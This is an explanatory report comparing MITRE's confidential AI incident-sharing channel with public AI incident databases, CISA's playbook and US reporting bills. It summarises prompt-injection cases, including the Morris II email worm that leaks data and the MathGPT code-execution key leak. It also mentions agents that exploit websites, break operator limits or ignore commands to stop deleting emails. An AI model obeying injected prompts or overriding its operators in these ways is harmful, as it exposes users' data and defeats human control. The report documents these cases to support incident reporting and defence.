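# MITRE's AI Incident Sharing Initiative compared with other AI incident databases and reporting rules

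## How MITRE's confidential AI incident sharing works

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, or in which someone attacks the system. Incident reporting systems collect accounts of these events to help others avoid a repeat or to hold someone accountable for the damage. Volunteers and international bodies run public databases of AI incidents, and some governments now require companies to report the most serious ones. In October 2024, MITRE, a US non-profit that operates research centres for the federal government, launched a confidential channel called AI Incident Sharing. Organisations can tell MITRE about attacks on their AI systems, or accidents involving them, and MITRE shares anonymised versions of the reports with a trusted group of other organisations.

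### What counts as an incident

Many things worth reporting are not incidents. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit or trigger. A chatbot that obeys instructions hidden in a web page has a vulnerability from the day it ships, even if no one has exploited it. A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as when an employee spots the hidden instruction in time to stop the chatbot from sending a customer's file to a stranger.

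Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Their own definition includes near misses. They use "hazard" for a condition of the system itself, which becomes a "situation" once the system interacts with the outside world. A situation can then lead to either a near miss or a "harm event". A reporting system that excludes near misses loses most of the events people could learn from. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents had caused no harm, and under 1% had caused major harm.

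The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts incidents by the part the AI plays in them. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May 2026, proposed two categories. In an AI cybersecurity incident, someone steals a model, poisons its training data or feeds it inputs that subvert it, and so compromises or imminently threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system or its data. In an AI-induced incident, the AI's use, misuse or malfunction does harm without any breach of its security. Examples include a criminal who uses a model to help make a bioweapon and a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions. NIST plans to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover attacks on AI and to write separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction.

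AI agents, which pursue a goal through a series of their own actions, soon made that division harder to maintain. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) It defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. If an attacker's hidden prompt caused the behaviour, the agencies treat the agent as instructed and do not class the event as a control incident. If an agent breaks into another company's computers on its own initiative, the event is a control incident and also a cybersecurity incident for that company.

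### Seven questions for any reporting system

Wei and Heim studied nine industries with established incident reporting, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, and identified seven dimensions on which their reporting systems differ.

| Dimension | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | What is the system for? | Learning about safety; accountability for harm |
| Actors | Who submits reports, and who receives them? | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments |
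| Type of incident | What kind of event does it cover? | Safety, rights or security |
| Level of risk materialised | How far must things have gone? | Hazard, situation, near miss, harm event |
| Enforcement | Must anyone report? | Voluntary; mandatory by law |
| Anonymity | Who knows the reporter's identity? | Open, confidential, anonymous |
| Action after the report | What does the recipient do with it? | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action |

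The answers to these questions depend on one another. People will not volunteer reports to a body that may fine them for what they disclose, and Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability. Their study excludes security incidents and information sharing among companies. MITRE's initiative largely covers both, so the questions apply to it more reliably than the evidence from hospitals and airlines.

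### From web form to trusted group

The initiative is voluntary, and its purpose is learning. It grew out of Secure AI, a project that MITRE's privately funded Center for Threat-Informed Defense began in June 2024 to expand ATLAS, MITRE's public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. The center's *Industry Leaders Expand Threat-Informed Defense to AI-Enabled Systems* (2024) asked companies for money, expertise and data on AI incidents. A first version of the reporting site went live that September, and MITRE announced it on 2 October.

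Anyone can report an incident through a public web form. MITRE (2024) asks for information about "attacks or accidents" involving AI-enabled systems, sets no minimum severity and does not mention near misses. In IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative* (2024), Christina Liaghati, MITRE's manager for trustworthy and secure AI, said her team deliberately made few fields compulsory so that sharing would be easier. The reports may therefore contain less detail for other companies to learn from. Liaghati and Baker (2024) also asked companies to share successful red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker, so an organisation can contribute without having suffered a real attack.

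The organisation submits its data under a data sharing agreement, and MITRE stores it in a protected database. Liaghati and Baker do not give the agreement's terms. MITRE's public accounts of the initiative leave out how long it keeps a report, whether the reporter can withdraw it, and what MITRE would do if a court demanded the report.

For the record itself, Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024), in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, started from STIX 2.1, a standard format for exchanging information on cyber threats. A STIX "bundle" holds machine-readable objects, such as an attacker, a tool or a weakness, and the links between them. MITRE's designers wanted four kinds of information in it:

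- the AI artefacts affected, for instance a model or a training set
- the affected system and its users
- the attacker
- how the victim detected the incident

With STIX, a bank's security team could in principle load a report into the software it already uses for other threats. The format also skews the record towards attacks. If a model deletes a customer's files by mistake, there is no attacker to enter, and Colter and colleagues do not explain how they handle such accidents. *Position* (2024) proposes a rival scheme for describing AI security incidents, which covers a system's intended purpose and supply chain more fully than MITRE's does.

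MITRE then sanitises the report and removes identifying details so that companies can share without worrying about their reputation, Liaghati told IT Brew. On Wei and Heim's scale, the system is confidential rather than anonymous, because MITRE has an agreement with the reporting organisation and assesses it for membership, so it knows who reported. MITRE can therefore go back with questions, which is difficult in an anonymous system. The details of an incident could still identify a company, since removing its name achieves little if only three companies run that kind of system. MITRE's descriptions of the initiative include no rules for what its staff must remove.

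MITRE shares the anonymised version with what it calls a community of trusted contributors. It promises to consider any organisation that submits a report for membership, but not to admit it. This gives companies a selfish reason to report, and it means that recipients tend to have submitted confidential reports of their own. MITRE does not disclose the members or the criteria for admission. Colter and colleagues place the initiative at the intersection of industry, government and a wider community, which leaves open whether the recipients include agencies with power over the organisations that report.

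When MITRE launched the site, it had not decided what members would receive beyond individual reports. Liaghati and Baker showed a dashboard of aggregate trends, which they labelled "notional", and asked companies what information would help them. They do not describe any investigation after a report, or any duty on recipients to act on one.

### The models: software flaws and aviation

MITRE compares the initiative with two programmes it already runs. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list of known software vulnerabilities, which MITRE runs on CISA's behalf. Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) pools aviation data to find and prevent hazards.

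The initiative resembles ASIAS more than CVE. CVE lists flaws that someone has already disclosed, and a flaw in a widely used product has one description and usually a fix. An incident happens to a particular victim, who may want to keep it secret, and an AI incident may not stem from the kind of flaw CVE lists. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued of AI agents that when a model finds and uses access it should not have reached, "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish."

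Aviation also supplies the best evidence that confidential reporting can work. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a separate US scheme, has received more than two million reports since 1975. Wei and Heim attribute its success partly to its host, NASA, which does not regulate airlines, and partly to a promise by the airline regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), not to use the reports to punish anyone, with certain exceptions. The US railway regulator copied the design and also had NASA run it, but a neutral host was evidently not enough. Only 23 of some 800 railroad companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim suspect that AI developers, who compete hard and guard their technical data, may be as difficult to recruit as the railroads.

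### Who took part

MITRE lists sixteen organisations that worked on Secure AI in 2024. Five are security companies (AttackIQ, BlueRock, Cato Networks, CrowdStrike and HiddenLayer) and three are banks (Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Standard Chartered). Microsoft, Intel, Fujitsu, Verizon Business, Booz Allen Hamilton and the hospital company HCA Healthcare also took part. The other two are membership bodies, the Cloud Security Alliance and FS-ISAC. Financial firms share threat information through FS-ISAC.

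*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) again lists sixteen participants for the phase of the research project that ended with the ATLAS updates of April 2026. Ten remained from the earlier list. BlueRock, Cato Networks, HiddenLayer, Intel and both membership bodies had left, and Ensign InfoSecurity, Fortinet, Lloyds Banking Group, National Australia Bank, Siemens and Sopra Steria had joined. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are on neither list, so the project has drawn mostly on companies that deploy or defend AI systems, with Microsoft the obvious exception. MITRE does not say whether the companies in the research project are the same ones that receive the confidential reports.

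### The public case studies are something else

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is public, and its contents are easily mistaken for the output of the confidential channel. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks, and organized it by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given stage) and technique (how). ATLAS also includes mitigations and case studies. It is based on real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups (MITRE, 2023).

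Liaghati and Baker label one 2024 case study, ShadowRay, an incident and another, Morris II, an exercise. ShadowRay was a real campaign against Ray, a framework for running AI workloads. Ray's interface for submitting jobs did not check whether the sender had permission, and security scans missed the gap because of a dispute over whether it was a vulnerability or a feature. Over seven months, unknown attackers stole sensitive data and used the victims' machines to mine cryptocurrency. Colter and colleagues put the cost at almost $1 billion. Morris II is a worm built as a demonstration, and it targets AI assistants that consult a user's stored emails before writing a reply. A malicious prompt in one email makes the assistant leak personal data and copy the prompt into its reply, which carries it to the next assistant. For ShadowRay, Liaghati and Baker cite published research by the company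 Oligo Security, so at least that case did not depend on a confidential report.

Since 2025, ATLAS has graded the evidence for each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "feasible" if researchers have shown that it works, "demonstrated" if it has succeeded in a red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. The same release contained 33 case studies. Cybersecurity Law Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* describes the confidential site and then immediately reports that MITRE had released 32 case studies. Given the similar totals, those 32 are very probably the public ATLAS entries of the time, and they don't show how many companies had reported in confidence.

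### What is known of results

MITRE does not give the number of confidential reports in its accounts of the project from 2024 to 2026. In *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (May 2025), Sundar listed faster incident sharing among four aims for the year and promised to circulate anonymised information about attacks and failures. A year later, Cunningham and Dotter reported that ATLAS had gained more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 new mitigations and more than 20 new case studies. They also announced a first Rapid Response Report, a quicker way of analysing an incident as it emerges, and a move to monthly updates. They do not mention the sharing site, its members or any warning that came from it.

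The site may still have been useful. Some of the new case studies could have started as confidential reports, and members may have received material that MITRE cannot publish. But publishing only the total number of reports would not expose anyone, and the total for ASRS is public.

In August 2026 an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations, convened by NVIDIA, proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) for confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses. SAFE's draft principles also include prompt notice to affected organisations and a governing body that no single vendor controls. Muncaster quotes the Linux Foundation, which published the proposal, as saying that there was "no broadly adopted community framework" for sharing AI operational failures in confidence. The foundation was promoting an alternative to MITRE's portal and had little reason to credit it,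 but the statement still suggests that most large companies were not using the portal almost two years after its launch.

### What a private host can promise

MITRE's agreement can bind MITRE and any recipients who sign something similar, but not a court, a regulator or an injured customer. As a private non-profit, MITRE cannot grant immunity or protect a report from legal discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant documents. ASRS reporters are better off because their protection comes from the FAA, which could otherwise punish them. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law shielded their reports from discovery. For AI incidents, Wei and Heim list discovery among the matters that policymakers should clarify, along with how antitrust law applies to companies that share safety information.

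Sharing may also create new duties for the company. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes the ongoing exchange of safety information from formal notice to an authority, and warns against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting obligations. A company that writes up an event for MITRE creates a record of when it learned of the event, which could matter if a law gives it a fixed number of days to notify a regulator.

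MITRE cannot fine anyone, which is an advantage because, as Wei and Heim note, hosts without regulatory power tend to win more trust from those reporting incidents. Any protection stronger than trust and a contract has to come from legislation, as it does for companies that share information with CISA.

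## Public databases: the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and AVID

Public databases have less need to protect the people who report to them, because they mostly collect what someone has already published. Human editors compile accounts of harm for the AI Incident Database (AIID), while the OECD uses language models to find incidents in the news. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) lists weaknesses in AI systems, whether or not they have hurt anyone.

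### The AI Incident Database

*Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) traces the AI Incident Database to late 2018, when McGregor saw companies repeating one another's mistakes with AI. He built the database with help from the Partnership on AI. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit he co-founded, now runs it.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Editors record what public sources allege and do not judge whether it is true. "Near harm" is narrower than the usual meaning of a near miss, because something outside the system must have prevented the damage. It counts as a near harm if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects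 its own abnormal movement and shuts down.

Editors ask five questions about each case:

- Is there a specific event?
- Can they identify an AI system?
- Did the system help cause the event, so that the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it?
- Was there harm, or a credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

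A deepfake scam counts as an incident in the AIID even if the software worked as its makers intended. Editors file a paper describing a theoretical attack as an "issue", the AIID's term for a hazard, rather than as an incident. A chatbot outage isn't an incident unless it causes real damage, however many users complain.

Anyone can submit a report through a web form, and editors review it before it enters the database. The editors also find many of the incidents themselves. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that most submitters had sent in a single report, while a handful had sent in hundreds. The most prolific submitters were current or former editors.

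In the AIID, a report is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing. An incident is the editors' short summary of one event, with a number, a date and the names of the alleged developer, deployer and victims. One incident can have many reports. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page lists 34 reports under Incident 1263, in which a Chinese state-linked group reportedly used Anthropic's Claude Code for cyber espionage. Editors attach news of a regulator's later investigation to the existing incident. They may record a "variant" if the same system causes a similar harm in a similar way again.

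Anyone can read or download the results, and other groups build on them. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), for instance, describes a project that uses language models to sort AIID reports under five classification schemes.

In mid-November 2026, the newest entry on the AI Incident Database home page was Incident 1828. The database probably holds slightly fewer incidents than that, since editors retire a number when they merge duplicates. It held 962 incidents when Richards and colleagues downloaded it in March 2025.

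Editors still face hard cases under these rules. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes four recurring problems. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which illustrates the first, authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when the algorithm came into use or when the harm ended, and editors could treat the scandal as one incident or as thousands. Repeated errors and accidents are also hard to separate into incidents. A translation tool may make the same offensive mistake for many users, and press accounts of car crashes often lack the technical detail needed to distinguish one crash from another.

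Some harms are visible only in aggregate. YouTube's recommendations reportedly showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the result, but it is unclear whether any individual viewer suffered harm. Finally, some facts cannot be established. The developer may have kept no logs, and no one can rerun the event without the AI to see whether the harm would have happened anyway. Paeth and colleagues expect this problem to persist even where the law requires reporting.

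The AIID names companies and is open to anyone, whereas MITRE removes the names and restricts who can read its reports. Most AIID entries concern harm to people, although the database also covers attacks on AI systems once they become public. Its weakness is that it can only record incidents that someone has already published. Incident 1828 took place in October 2026, when AI agents in a safety test run by the firm Trajectory Labs attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. It is in the database because Epoch AI wrote about it.

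### The OECD monitor

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. Harm includes damage to health, property, communities or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of human, labour or intellectual property rights. The monitor also records hazards that could plausibly lead to one of these harms.

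No one needs to submit anything. Since November 2024 the monitor has worked as follows:

1. Event Registry, a news-monitoring service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening. The OECD takes the groups that concern AI, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model discards groups that look irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
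3. The models then label each article separately, and the most common label wins.
4. Another model writes a title, a summary and details such as the type of harm, using three articles from different outlets.
5. The same model checks each new entry against the ten most similar existing ones and groups those that belong together.

The OECD does not verify the news stories. It collects articles for only four days after an event and warns that later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. Its monitor could therefore list a lawsuit filed months after an accident as a second incident, whereas AIID editors would add it to the first.

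The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. Its methodology page gives the average intake as around 10 a day in one place and 30 in another. An earlier version of the OECD page listed about 17,629 in mid-September, so the total grew by roughly 25 a day between the two dates.

Some entries record public warnings about AI rather than events. On 2 December the monitor logged a hazard because Elon Musk had warned in interviews that AI could wipe out humanity. It logged another because the Greek prime minister had told students about deepfakes. The OECD defines a hazard as a circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm, which does not cover a speech about a danger. The models seem to classify talk of a risk as a hazard, so the number of hazards depends partly on how often public figures voice concern about AI.

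The OECD has developed a common reporting framework, a shared set of fields for describing an incident. According to the OECD, it lets countries report incidents in the same way while adapting their responses to domestic law. The monitor already uses some of the framework's fields, including country, industry and affected groups. McGregor says the framework drew on the AIID's work and prompted the standards bodies ETSI and ISO to start developing incident standards. The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents under the framework, and it plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. Both would reduce the monitor's dependence on the press. For now the monitor, like the AIID, is public and names companies, but it has no channel for the unpublished incidents that MITRE seeks.

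### AVID

AVID's entries describe ways in which AI systems can fail. Like the AIID, AVID was inspired by the CVE list of software vulnerabilities, but it follows that model more closely than the AIID does. An entry needs evidence that a model, dataset or system has a weakness, but not that the weakness has harmed anyone. Contributors supply the evidence, and AVID's maintainers decide what to publish.

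AVID's taxonomy has three domains: security, ethics and performance. Poisoned training data falls under security, a hiring model that marks down women's applications under ethics, and a vision model that fails in poor light under performance. A weakness can belong to more than one domain. Developers can use the taxonomy as a list of things to test before release, which is harder to do with a collection of news stories.

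AVID had only about 40 entries as of January 2025. It is more like ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques, than MITRE's confidential incident-sharing portal, but it covers bias and unreliability as well as attacks. Readers can't tell from AVID or ATLAS how often a weakness has hurt someone.

### Why the totals cannot be compared

The OECD's total is more than ten times the AIID's highest incident number. That does not mean the OECD has found ten times as much harm. Judging by their published rules, the databases and MITRE's portal would probably treat the same events like this:

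| Event | AIID | OECD monitor | AVID | MITRE's portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scammers clone a daughter's voice to defraud her mother | Incident | Incident, if the press covers it | No entry | Unclear, as nobody attacked an AI system |
| Researchers show that a model leaks its training data | Issue | Hazard, if the press covers it | Entry | Eligible as a red-team exercise |
| A celebrity warns that AI could end humanity | Excluded | Hazard | No entry | Outside its scope |
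| A data company sues over the use of its database to train a model | Probably excluded | Incident | No entry | Outside its scope |
| A bank's AI agent deletes customer files and the bank tells no one | Missing | Missing | Missing | Included only if the bank reports it |

The fourth row resembles a real case. In December 2026, the OECD monitor logged a lawsuit by Icecat, a Dutch data company, as an incident. Icecat alleges that OpenAI scraped its product database to train ChatGPT. AIID editors do not count an event as an incident merely because someone collected data for AI training.

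Even within one database, a rising count may not mean that AI incidents are becoming more common. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reported that the AIID had added 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026, and warned against treating clusters among them as a measure of frequency. At least fifteen of the additions concern Kosovo. Atherton, an AIID editor, had noticed reports of AI-generated media around the country's election and spent a few weeks searching back through the local press. Kosovo may therefore have no more AI incidents than its neighbours.

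Journalists still use the counts as a trend. Booth (2026), in TIME, wrote that AI's potential for harm had become clearer, then cited a 50% annual rise in AIID incidents from 2022 to 2024. The rise may be real, but it also reflects press interest and editors' time. The AIID also continually updates its figures, including those for past years, according to a note in Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). The OECD monitor offers a partial correction by charting incidents as a share of all AI news. The OECD says this share has fallen.

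### How useful the records are

*Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) tested whether a policymaker could use the AIID and the OECD monitor to learn how AI affects American workers, with data taken from both on 1 August 2024. The OECD monitor had a ready-made label for workers, and a search for US entries since January 2023 returned 600 incidents with 6,744 news reports. Of these, 35% were future threats, compared with 25% in the monitor as a whole. The figure was 70% in arts and entertainment.

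The AIID had no label for labour incidents, so Ledford searched all 721 of its incidents for seven terms, such as "hiring" and "workplace". Ledford read the reports for the 126 matches and judged 57 to be about labour. The search terms were unreliable. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" concerned labour, but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" did.

Ledford concluded that neither database was detailed or reliable enough to support labour policy. The OECD's label covered both people whose jobs AI was changing and the engineers building it, and heavy coverage of the Hollywood strikes may have inflated entertainment's share. Ledford excluded speculative harms from the AIID set but accepted the OECD's labels, so the gap between 600 and 57 does not show that the AIID missed most cases. Without an independent list of labour incidents, the study could not measure how many cases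 the databases lack, though it does show how hard their records are to search. The OECD has since changed its method, so repeating the study might give different numbers.

Other critics argue that press reports rarely contain enough technical detail for an engineer to avoid the same failure. Richards and colleagues accept this but point to an exception, the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Unlike most AI incidents, it was officially investigated. The investigators published detailed findings, and a later study identified 24 sources of risk from the public record.

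The AIID asked developers and deployers to respond to incidents. By March 2025, its editors had tagged 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, as responses. Richards and colleagues judged that only five of these were official responses from the companies responsible. None of the five contained enough technical detail to learn from, and no company appeared to have submitted one directly.

Richards and colleagues argue that the database is still valuable as a record of how people react to AI failures. When fake nude images of students circulated at a New Jersey high school, AIID reports showed parents organising, police investigating without any images as evidence, and state politicians promising a new law. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay abused users, but opened a formal investigation when its AI harmed an organisation. These cases are suggestive, but 48 incidents are too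 few to establish a pattern.

Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of those with responses. This difference depends partly on how editors applied the "response" label, so it may not mean that anonymous harms provoke the strongest reaction. The editors had set out to tag companies' statements but ended up also tagging what victims and legislators did. The October 2026 guide defines a response more broadly, as any concrete action taken because of an incident, including by a regulator or a court.

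### Why companies and governments stay away

McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would run their own databases and share them. Eight years later, he concedes that this has not happened, and he blames liability. A claimant has to show harm to win damages under tort law, and an incident record describes harm. Engineers need a frank internal account of what went wrong to prevent a repeat, but a claimant's lawyers would look for the same account in discovery.

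He cites a March 2026 verdict in which a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about two thousand similar suits were pending. Companies that fear similar liability for AI instead collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without mentioning harm. He advises them to have in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. That might make products safer, but outsiders would learn nothing from it.

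Governments have long collected data on software vulnerabilities, which most companies consider to be in their interest. Records of harmful products, however, expose powerful companies to lawsuits, and McGregor notes that the US consumer safety regulator's authority to publish such data is still contested. He therefore advises governments to start with AI security incidents, label them clearly as such, and collect data on other harms once they have the capacity. He sees H.R. 9333, a bill before Congress, as a possible way to do this.

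His explanation fits the shortage of company responses in the AIID, but it is incomplete. Companies also face lawsuits over data breaches, so a record of a security incident can hurt them in court too. There is also little public evidence that many companies have used MITRE's portal, despite its focus on security. Starting with security may make it easier for governments to propose collecting incident reports without making companies much more willing to submit them.

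It would also leave out most of what the AIID records. Atherton sorted the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 into ten groups, and only 11 fell under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Some of those were not security breaches either. In one, an AI agent reportedly tried to delete a Meta employee's emails and ignored her commands to stop. At least nine in ten of the new entries would probably have gone uncounted. They include wrongful arrests after false facial recognition matches, robotaxi collisions, sexual deepfakes of schoolchildren and suicides after long conversations with chatbots, and most of these cases involved no security breach.

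## The US government: CISA's playbook and the reporting bills in Congress

The federal government already starts with security, as McGregor advises. On 14 January 2025, CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with companies and other governments. The playbook explains how companies can report attacks on AI systems, and it expressly excludes AI safety, fairness and ethics. Following it is voluntary. Three bills before Congress would go further, and two would make reporting compulsory for developers of the most powerful models.

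### The playbook

The playbook grew out of two tabletop exercises in 2024, in which participants talked through how they would respond to an attack. Microsoft hosted one and the data company Scale AI hosted the other. According to CISA, about 150 AI specialists from government, industry and partner countries took part. Companies that endorsed the playbook include HiddenLayer, which also worked on MITRE's Secure AI project in 2024.

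The playbook defines an AI cybersecurity incident as an event that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, other systems that the AI enables or creates, or information stored on any of them. This definition closely matches the first of NIST's two categories. Because an imminent danger is enough, some near misses qualify. Companies can also report vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited.

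A report takes this route:

1. The company decides how far the information may travel. It states any handling restrictions and adds a Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) label. TLP:RED keeps the information with the people who receive it, while TLP:CLEAR allows anyone to publish it.
2. The company works through a checklist, which covers what happened, what it affected and what the attacker did. It can submit the answers through CISA's encrypted web form, in which case it should also email a JCDC representative.
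3. CISA sorts the report by urgency and checks whether it is accurate.
4. CISA removes the victim's identity before passing the information to others.
5. Analysts enrich the report with what CISA and its partners know from other sources, such as earlier attacks that used the same method.
6. CISA and its partners take defensive action. They might publish a warning, for example, or help a software maker fix the weakness.

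CISA describes these as steps it "may take", so a company cannot count on any of them. CISA still explains more than MITRE, which does not say what happens after a report. The playbook lists MITRE's portal as another place to report, and a company could sensibly use both, because CISA is better placed to act on an attack in progress and MITRE also accepts reports of accidents.

### The MathGPT example

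The playbook illustrates the process with a 2023 attack on MathGPT, taken from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. MathGPT was a public website that answered maths questions using GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. GPT-3 was poor at exact arithmetic but fairly good at programming, so the site had it turn each question into a short program, then ran the program and displayed the answer.

An outsider found that he could make the model write programs of his choosing by typing instructions where the site expected a question. One program revealed the settings of the computer that hosted the site, including the secret key that gave MathGPT access to GPT-3. A thief could have used the key at the site's expense. Another program never finished and stopped the site from responding. He told the developers what he had done, and they blocked some kinds of input and replaced the key.

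The attack fits CISA's definition in two ways, since the leaked key was a breach of confidentiality and the frozen site was a loss of availability. In a report, the developers would have named the model, the component that ran the code it wrote and the exposed key. They could have labeled the details as restricted until they had replaced the key, then relaxed the label. CISA could then have warned other companies without naming MathGPT. The warning would have been useful because any application that runs code written by a model without checking it may have the same weakness.

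MathGPT is an easy case for the playbook because it involved an outside attacker, a familiar kind of breach and a quick fix. The playbook would not have covered a case where the site gave thousands of pupils incorrect arithmetic.

CISA called the playbook "a living document", and its then director, Jen Easterly, promised regular updates. But the copy on CISA's website still has the original date, and CISA appears not to have published a later edition. The playbook therefore predates the October 2026 guidance on "control incidents", which CISA helped to write.

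### What protects a company that reports

Companies that share information with CISA can rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. (The Act and the agency have the same initials but are otherwise separate.) Its protections have four main parts:

- The public cannot obtain the shared information through freedom-of-information requests.
- Regulators cannot use it to regulate the company's lawful activities or to take enforcement action over them.
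- Nobody can sue the company for sharing it, provided the company followed the Act's rules. One rule is to remove personal information that has nothing to do with the threat.
- Sharing it does not waive legal privilege, such as the confidentiality of advice from the company's lawyers.

The Act covers information that companies share with each other as well as with the government (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Parts of a report to MITRE may therefore qualify, in which case the company could rely on the Act as well as a contract.

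The law protects only "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". An indicator is information that helps identify a threat, such as an attacker's method or the weakness it exploits. A defensive measure detects or blocks the threat. In the MathGPT case, the law would probably cover the malicious inputs and the filter against them, but probably not an explanation of why nobody had tested the site for such inputs, even though other companies might learn more from the explanation.

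The immunity also covers only the act of sharing, so a customer whose data leaked can still sue over the leak. Sharing information about an accident may not be protected at all. If a bank's AI agent deletes customer files by mistake, for example, the bank may have no threat indicator to share.

### A law that keeps expiring

The Act was in force in early December 2026, but only until 11 December. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* describes the short extensions that followed, the first of which ran to 30 January 2026. After another brief gap, President Trump signed a renewal on 3 February. It applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to the law firm Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key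 cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a stopgap funding bill then moved the deadline from the end of September to 11 December.

Another short extension seems more likely than a long lapse. Federal funding runs out on the same day, and Congress has repeatedly attached the Act's renewal to funding bills and could do so again. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) calls a further stopgap the most likely outcome. Senator Mike Rounds expected the stopgap to last until February or March.

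A longer renewal depends on the annual defence bill. The House version would extend the Act by ten years, but the Senate version has no such provision. Thirty-five business groups urged negotiators on 1 November to keep the extension. Starks reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, will support a long extension only with new limits on the agency CISA, whose past work he considers a threat to free speech. The Trump administration's senior cyber officials want the extension without conditions.

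If the Act lapsed, information that companies had already shared under it would stay protected, but new reports would not. The February renewal covered the earlier gaps retroactively, but a company dealing with an attack during one of them could not have known that it would. Its lawyers would have had good reason to tell it to wait before sharing information, just when a warning would have been most useful to others.

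### H.R. 9333: a national database of flaws

Congress has considered federal collection of AI incident data before. In 2024, Deborah Ross, a Democrat from North Carolina, introduced H.R. 9720, which would have directed NIST to add AI vulnerabilities to its national vulnerability database and to study voluntary tracking of AI incidents. The House science committee approved the bill, but it died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

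The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), H.R. 9333, is based on the same idea. Ross offered the current text to the science committee in June 2026 to replace the original bill. Under it, NIST would consult CISA and run a voluntary programme to collect "AI flaws" in a national database. NIST could build a new database or adapt an existing one.

The bill defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone or something to violate a policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. The policy may be unwritten, and a flaw need not involve malice or harm. A chatbot has a flaw if users can persuade it to explain how to make a poison, or if it encourages self-harm unprompted. This definition is broader than the scope of CISA's playbook, which would cover either case only if it also endangered the system's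 security.

The bill treats incidents more cautiously. NIST would convene companies, researchers and civil society groups to "consider" a voluntary process for tracking them and assess whether it would be worth the cost. The participants would also agree on categories that separate security incidents from safety incidents, much as McGregor recommends. The bill sets no date for the database or any incident-tracking process, only a three-year deadline for a report to Congress.

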